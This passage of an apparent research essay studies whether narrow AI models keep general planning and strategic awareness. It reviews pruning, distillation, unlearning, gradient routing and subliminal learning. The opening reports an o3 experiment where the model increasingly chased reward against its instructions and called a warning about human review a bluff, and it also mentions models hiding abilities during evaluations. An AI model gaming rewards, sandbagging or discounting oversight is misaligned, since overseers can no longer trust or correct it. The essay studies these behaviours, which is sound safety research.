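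A small experiment with saved versions of o3 shows how hard it is to identify a model's goal. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), the model receives an instruction and a hint that it will earn more reward by giving an odd number instead. It followed the hint more often as RL progressed. By the end, it sometimes did so even when told in the prompt that this was misaligned or that people would review its reasoning. It sometimes dismissed the warning about review as a bluff.

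One commenter argued that a model with long-term plans would not give itself away so easily, which would favour the second explanation. A reply pointed out that such a model might expect its developers to deploy it anyway. It added that RL could have taught a model with long-term goals to pursue reward as a rule of thumb, because doing so had always worked. Both kinds of model would then behave the same way in this experiment.

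Researchers could separate the explanations by changing what an agent stands to gain:

| Change to the experiment | Strategic awareness | Search for a higher score | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra access can't raise this score but would be useful in later tasks | The agent takes the access if it has goals beyond the current task | The agent ignores the access | The result depends on how much the situation resembles familiar text |
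| The agent knows that nobody will score its work | The agent still seeks access that serves its other goals | The agent loses interest in the scorer and the access | Little change |
| The prompt describes the same consequences in plain, unfamiliar terms | Little change | Little change | The behaviour becomes rarer |
| The training text contains no accounts of AI systems evading tests | The behaviour can still appear if the agent can infer what access would do | The behaviour can still appear through RL | The behaviour becomes rarer |

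No single row would settle the question. An agent might keep studying the scorer purely out of habit when there is no score, like the Sokoban agent with its circles. Researchers could retrain the agent briefly on unscored tasks to see whether the habit fades. They would also need to offer several kinds of advantage, because an agent that has learned to value internet access for coding might take it automatically but ignore money or an offer to run for longer.

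The deployment-threshold experiment is a partial version of such a test. The model's reasoning changed when the consequences of a high score changed, which is difficult to explain as a reaction to test-like wording. But imitation could still have contributed, because stories about AI systems that hide their abilities also tend to give them a reason to hide them. Repeating the experiment on a model pretrained without such stories, using filters like those of Tice and colleagues, would help measure how much imitation contributed.

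## Removing general abilities by pruning and distillation

If a specialized system inherits broad knowledge and planning from a general model, its developer can try to remove what its job doesn't require. Pruning deletes parts of the model, while distillation trains another model, usually a smaller one, to copy the original's outputs on the wanted task. Developers use both methods mostly to save memory and computing power. Michaud and colleagues, whose parity experiments showed that broad training can help a network learn a narrow task, also studied whether these methods can make a general network narrow.

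### Scoring and deleting neurons

To prune a model for Python, a developer collects Python files and measures the model's average loss *L*, its error in predicting the next token. She then switches off one neuron by setting all the weights into and out of it to zero, and measures the loss again. The neuron's score is

*s* = | average *L* without the neuron − average *L* with it |.

The developer scores every neuron, deletes those with the lowest scores until the model is as small as she wants, and then retrains the smaller model on Python.

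Testing every neuron separately takes too long in a large model. Michaud and colleagues therefore estimate the scores from a single calculation of how the loss changes with each weight *w*:

*s* ≈ | Σ *w* × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*) |,

adding up over the neuron's weights. This assumes that the loss would keep changing at the same rate all the way to zero. Both scores also consider one neuron at a time. If two neurons do the same work, deleting either one changes little, so both get low scores and the developer may delete both.

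Extra training before pruning can make a network easier to cut. Michaud and colleagues used a penalty called the group lasso, which changes the quantity that training minimizes to

*L* + *λ* × Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights),

where the outer sum covers all neurons and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with two weights, 3 and 4, adds 5 to the sum. The square root matters because it keeps the pressure on a neuron constant as its weights shrink, so a neuron that contributes little to the wanted task goes all the way to zero. Without the square root, the pressure would fade and leave many neurons with small weights.

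### Copying a teacher's outputs

In distillation, a teacher model gives each possible output *i* a score *z*ᵢ. The developer converts the scores into probabilities with

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum covers all possible outputs and *T* is called the temperature. She does the same for the student and trains it to minimize KL(*p*_teacher ‖ *p*_student), averaged over the training examples. Suppose a teacher looks at a handwritten 4 and scores three possibilities:

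| Digit | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 2 | At *T* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 36.7% |
| 9 | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 33.2% |
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 30.1% |

A higher temperature gives more weight to the teacher's less likely answers, which contain information about how digits resemble one another. This helps the student learn, but it can also teach a student trained only on pictures of even digits something about 9s.

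### Parity, even digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues first trained small networks on two composite parity tasks, each built from three simple ones, and tried to keep one composite task and remove the other. They pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task with 1,000 steps of retraining. Often they could also restore some of the unwanted skill, because the two tasks shared neurons. How much the tasks overlapped in the network depended heavily on the random seed. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted task with the group lasso penalty, they could prune more aggressively and could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

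They then took a network that recognized all ten digits and tried to produce a small one that recognized even digits with 97% accuracy. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

To make a Python model, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, and retrained it on code. They compared it with new networks trained on code, either directly or by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Pruning gave a lower loss for a given size and amount of Python data. The comparison doesn't count the text used to pretrain Llama, so the result applies to developers who already have a general model.

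However, after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well as deleting the parts with the lowest scores. The scoring method therefore had not isolated a set of neurons specific to Python. If it makes no difference which neurons are deleted, there is little reason to expect pruning to remove knowledge of law or history in particular.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the digit and Python models outside their narrow tasks. The experiments show how to make a small model good at Python, but not whether it has lost other abilities. The pruned Llama may still be able to answer many questions about unrelated subjects, such as Roman history.

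### Tests outside the wanted task

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, measured how much general ability models lose through distillation. They used a version of GPT-3.5 as the teacher and models from FlanT5, a general-purpose family, as the students. The teacher generated 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 school mathematics problems, and the students were trained on those that reached the right answer. Fu and colleagues then tested the students on BigBench-Hard, 26 difficult tasks on varied subjects, asking for either the answer alone or an answer with written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after distillation.

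| Student's parameters | School mathematics | BigBench-Hard, answer only | BigBench-Hard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Fu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a small model has limited capacity, so it has to give up general ability to become good at one thing. But many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice, and a model that guessed would score well above zero. The students had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form, so their scores are weak evidence of what they still knew. Because they started as general models, some of the missing ability may also have remained in their weights, like the skills that Jain and colleagues recovered from under a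 "wrapper".

Pruning experiments on mixture-of-experts models are more informative. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) ranked these experts by how strongly the router relied on them for mathematics, science and coding. They then deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for one subject but not for the others, without retraining the model.

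| Experts deleted | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Coding only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each deletion mainly damaged the subject it targeted. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so its drop is about three problems, but the pattern is the same in all three subjects. The choice of what to keep also mattered much more than it did for Llama. When Dong and colleagues kept the half of the experts that mattered most for each test's subject, the average over eight tests was 66.6, compared with 67.2 for the full model and 17.4 for a random half. Retraining may have hidden such a difference in Llama, and a router pushes experts to specialize in a way that ordinary neurons are not.

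One of the eight tests, AgentBench-OS, has the model carry out tasks on a computer. The full model scored 40.5, compared with 37.9 when it kept only the best half of its experts and 27.3 when it kept only the best quarter. A developer who pruned DeepSeek-R1 for computer tasks could therefore remove half of its experts and keep nearly all of its skill as an agent.

Pruning a model using one kind of data doesn't always remove its other abilities. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that a Qwen model pruned to half its experts using mathematical text kept the intended skill, solving 89.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.1% before. But Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, used only English text to choose which experts of gpt-oss-20b to keep, and the model remained strong in seven languages. An ability can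 evidently survive even if the data used for pruning contain no examples of it, perhaps because it relies on the same experts as the abilities that the data do cover.

Few researchers have measured planning in compressed models. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that covers planning, tool use and breaking a job into steps. Storing each weight in 4 bits lowered scores for tool use and workflow generation by 1% to 3%, but accuracy on realistic applications fell by 10% to 15%. Long tasks may suffer more because small errors accumulate. However, the researchers compressed the models without trying to specialize them. None of these experiments measured situational or strategic awareness.

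### How quickly removed abilities return

A low score after pruning or distillation is reassuring only if it stays low. Researchers have studied this most closely for unlearning, which is training or editing a model to remove a particular ability. One common method trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on unwanted text while preserving its performance on everything else. The ability then appears to be gone, but a few steps of fine-tuning on the unwanted text usually restore it.

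Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a better unlearning method could stop a model from quickly relearning a removed ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English model's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. An unlearning method that only changes a model's outputs could hardly do better. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights had kept something that didn't show in its outputs.

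A third model, trained from random weights on the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Distilling these into randomly initialized students again made Korean much slower to relearn. Experiments that removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract gave similar results. The students learned to match their teachers' outputs but did not copy the weights that still held the hidden ability.

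Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random noise.

With *α* = 0 the model is unchanged, and with *α* = *β* = 1 it is a new random network. More damage made the removal last longer but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the ability returned as slowly as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining. The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, an existing general model from which the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to weapons. The method slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect they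 repaired this model with too little data.

These results complicate the case for pruning. Pruning was more efficient than distillation in Michaud and colleagues' experiments because it reuses the general model's weights, but those weights also retain suppressed abilities. A developer who wants to make a good small model with little compute should probably prune. If she also needs the unwanted abilities to stay removed, she may have to use more compute to distill the general model into a student trained from scratch.

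### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer who controls pretraining can decide in advance which part of a network will store knowledge of a subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that multiplies the weight updates from each training example by a mask that depends on the example and usually consists of zeros and ones. If documents about biology can change only a reserved group of weights, the developer can delete that group after training.

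Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where biology made up about 4% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training on biology articles changed only these parts. For some of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parts so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

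After deleting the reserved parts, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology. The model needed 350 steps to do as well on biology as one that had learned the subject normally. A model trained on data with no articles on biology or related sciences also needed 350 steps, while one that had gone through a standard unlearning method needed 50. The main drawback was that training needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

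Gradient routing also works despite labelling mistakes that would make a filter fail. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, intending to remove its Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. Once the labelled stories had made the reserved part of the model good at Spanish, the unlabelled ones mostly changed that part too.

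In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could then switch on cybersecurity for one customer and virology for another. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training the model on that subject. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter models by routing unwanted behaviour into add-on weights that developers can remove.

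All of this requires knowing which examples teach the unwanted ability. That is feasible for virology but harder for the knowledge behind strategic awareness, which is scattered through many kinds of text. Planning isn't a subject, and in a coding system, the examples that teach it may be the same ones that teach programming. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, clean separation may be impossible by any method. They also don't know whether later training, such as RL, would undo the separation.

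### Traits carried by unrelated data

Lee and colleagues' student models did not acquire abilities that their teachers no longer displayed. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a result that seems to conflict with this. They told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named cats more often than before fine-tuning. The researchers called this *subliminal learning*.

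Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. A change to the weights that makes a model prefer cats will also slightly change the numbers it produces. A student that starts from the same weights can most easily learn to produce those numbers through a similar change, which also makes it prefer cats. A student with different starting weights would learn them through a different change. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started differently.

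Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference can transfer between models without a shared starting point, though the effect is usually much weaker. They fine-tuned small Pythia models to prefer an animal, trained students on number sequences those models generated, and compared these students with others whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical rise in its probability of naming the animal in those cases.

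| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students above all comparison students | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

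Tang and colleagues also distilled the teachers' full probabilities. Even when a text never mentions bears, a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability, and a student can learn the preference from this, much as it can learn about 9s from a teacher's probabilities for a picture of a 4. Removing animal names from the ten most likely tokens that the student copied at each point greatly reduced the transfer of the preference, but did not eliminate it when the teacher and student were the same model.

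The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a low-rank correction (LoRA). It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when its instructions matched those used in training, 12.9% with no instructions, and 8.9% before training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect is typically absent under full fine-tuning, and that limiting how much a model can change makes it stronger. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in one small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex idea, that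 AI is superior to humans.

The students in these experiments acquired preferences, but nobody has shown that a student can learn to plan, or learn facts about companies and computers, from random numbers generated by a planner. Subliminal learning is therefore more a reason to worry about a distilled specialist's tendencies than about its abilities. The worry is greatest when a developer uses LoRA to train a student from the same base model as its teacher. Lee and colleagues' lower-compute method also gives the student part of its teacher's weights, so in principle it could pass on unwanted tendencies more easily than starting from random weights would.

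### Many skills or one general procedure

How far these methods can go depends on what makes a general model competent, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. The model may have learned a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers could, in principle, move the skills for one job into a small network and leave the rest behind. Or most of its competence may come from a single general procedure that it applies to different subjects. A specialist would then need that procedure to do its job well, and could use it for much else once it had the relevant knowledge.

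DeepSeek-R1 shows signs of both. *PreMoE* (2025) compared the experts that matter most for different subjects. Any two subjects shared only 4% to 16% of their top two experts per layer, but 80% to 86% of their top 128. That second overlap is far above chance, since two random selections of 128 from 256 experts would share about half. The deletion experiment is consistent with this overlap, because DeepSeek-R1 kept most of its mathematical ability after losing the experts that only mathematics relied on. The model's knowledge of each subject may be partly separate, and much of its reasoning may be shared across subjects.

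If planning is part of what the subjects share, pruning a model for code would preserve it, because long coding tasks need it. Knowledge of governments and corporate control could still be removable, since most programs don't depend on it. Researchers could test whether planning is shared by finding the experts most active when a model plans a long coding task, deleting them, and asking the model to plan a journey or a company's budget. If those plans also got much worse while the model could still recall the relevant facts, planning would look like one general procedure. If they stayed as good as before, the model would have learned to plan separately in each domain, and a developer could hope to keep one kind of planning without the others.
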